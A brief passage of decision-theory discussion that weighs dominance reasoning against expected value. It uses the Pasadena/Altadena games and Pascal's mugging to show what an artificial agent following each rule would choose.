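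*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) objects to making dominance the whole of decision theory. It argues that it is absurd to say neither of two options is more rational whenever neither dominates the other, and it recommends dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. An artificial agent would likewise need a further rule for choosing among the options that dominance permits. If that rule is expected value, the agent will choose Altadena over Pasadena by dominance, but it will still pay the mugger, because the mugger's offer has a finite expectation.
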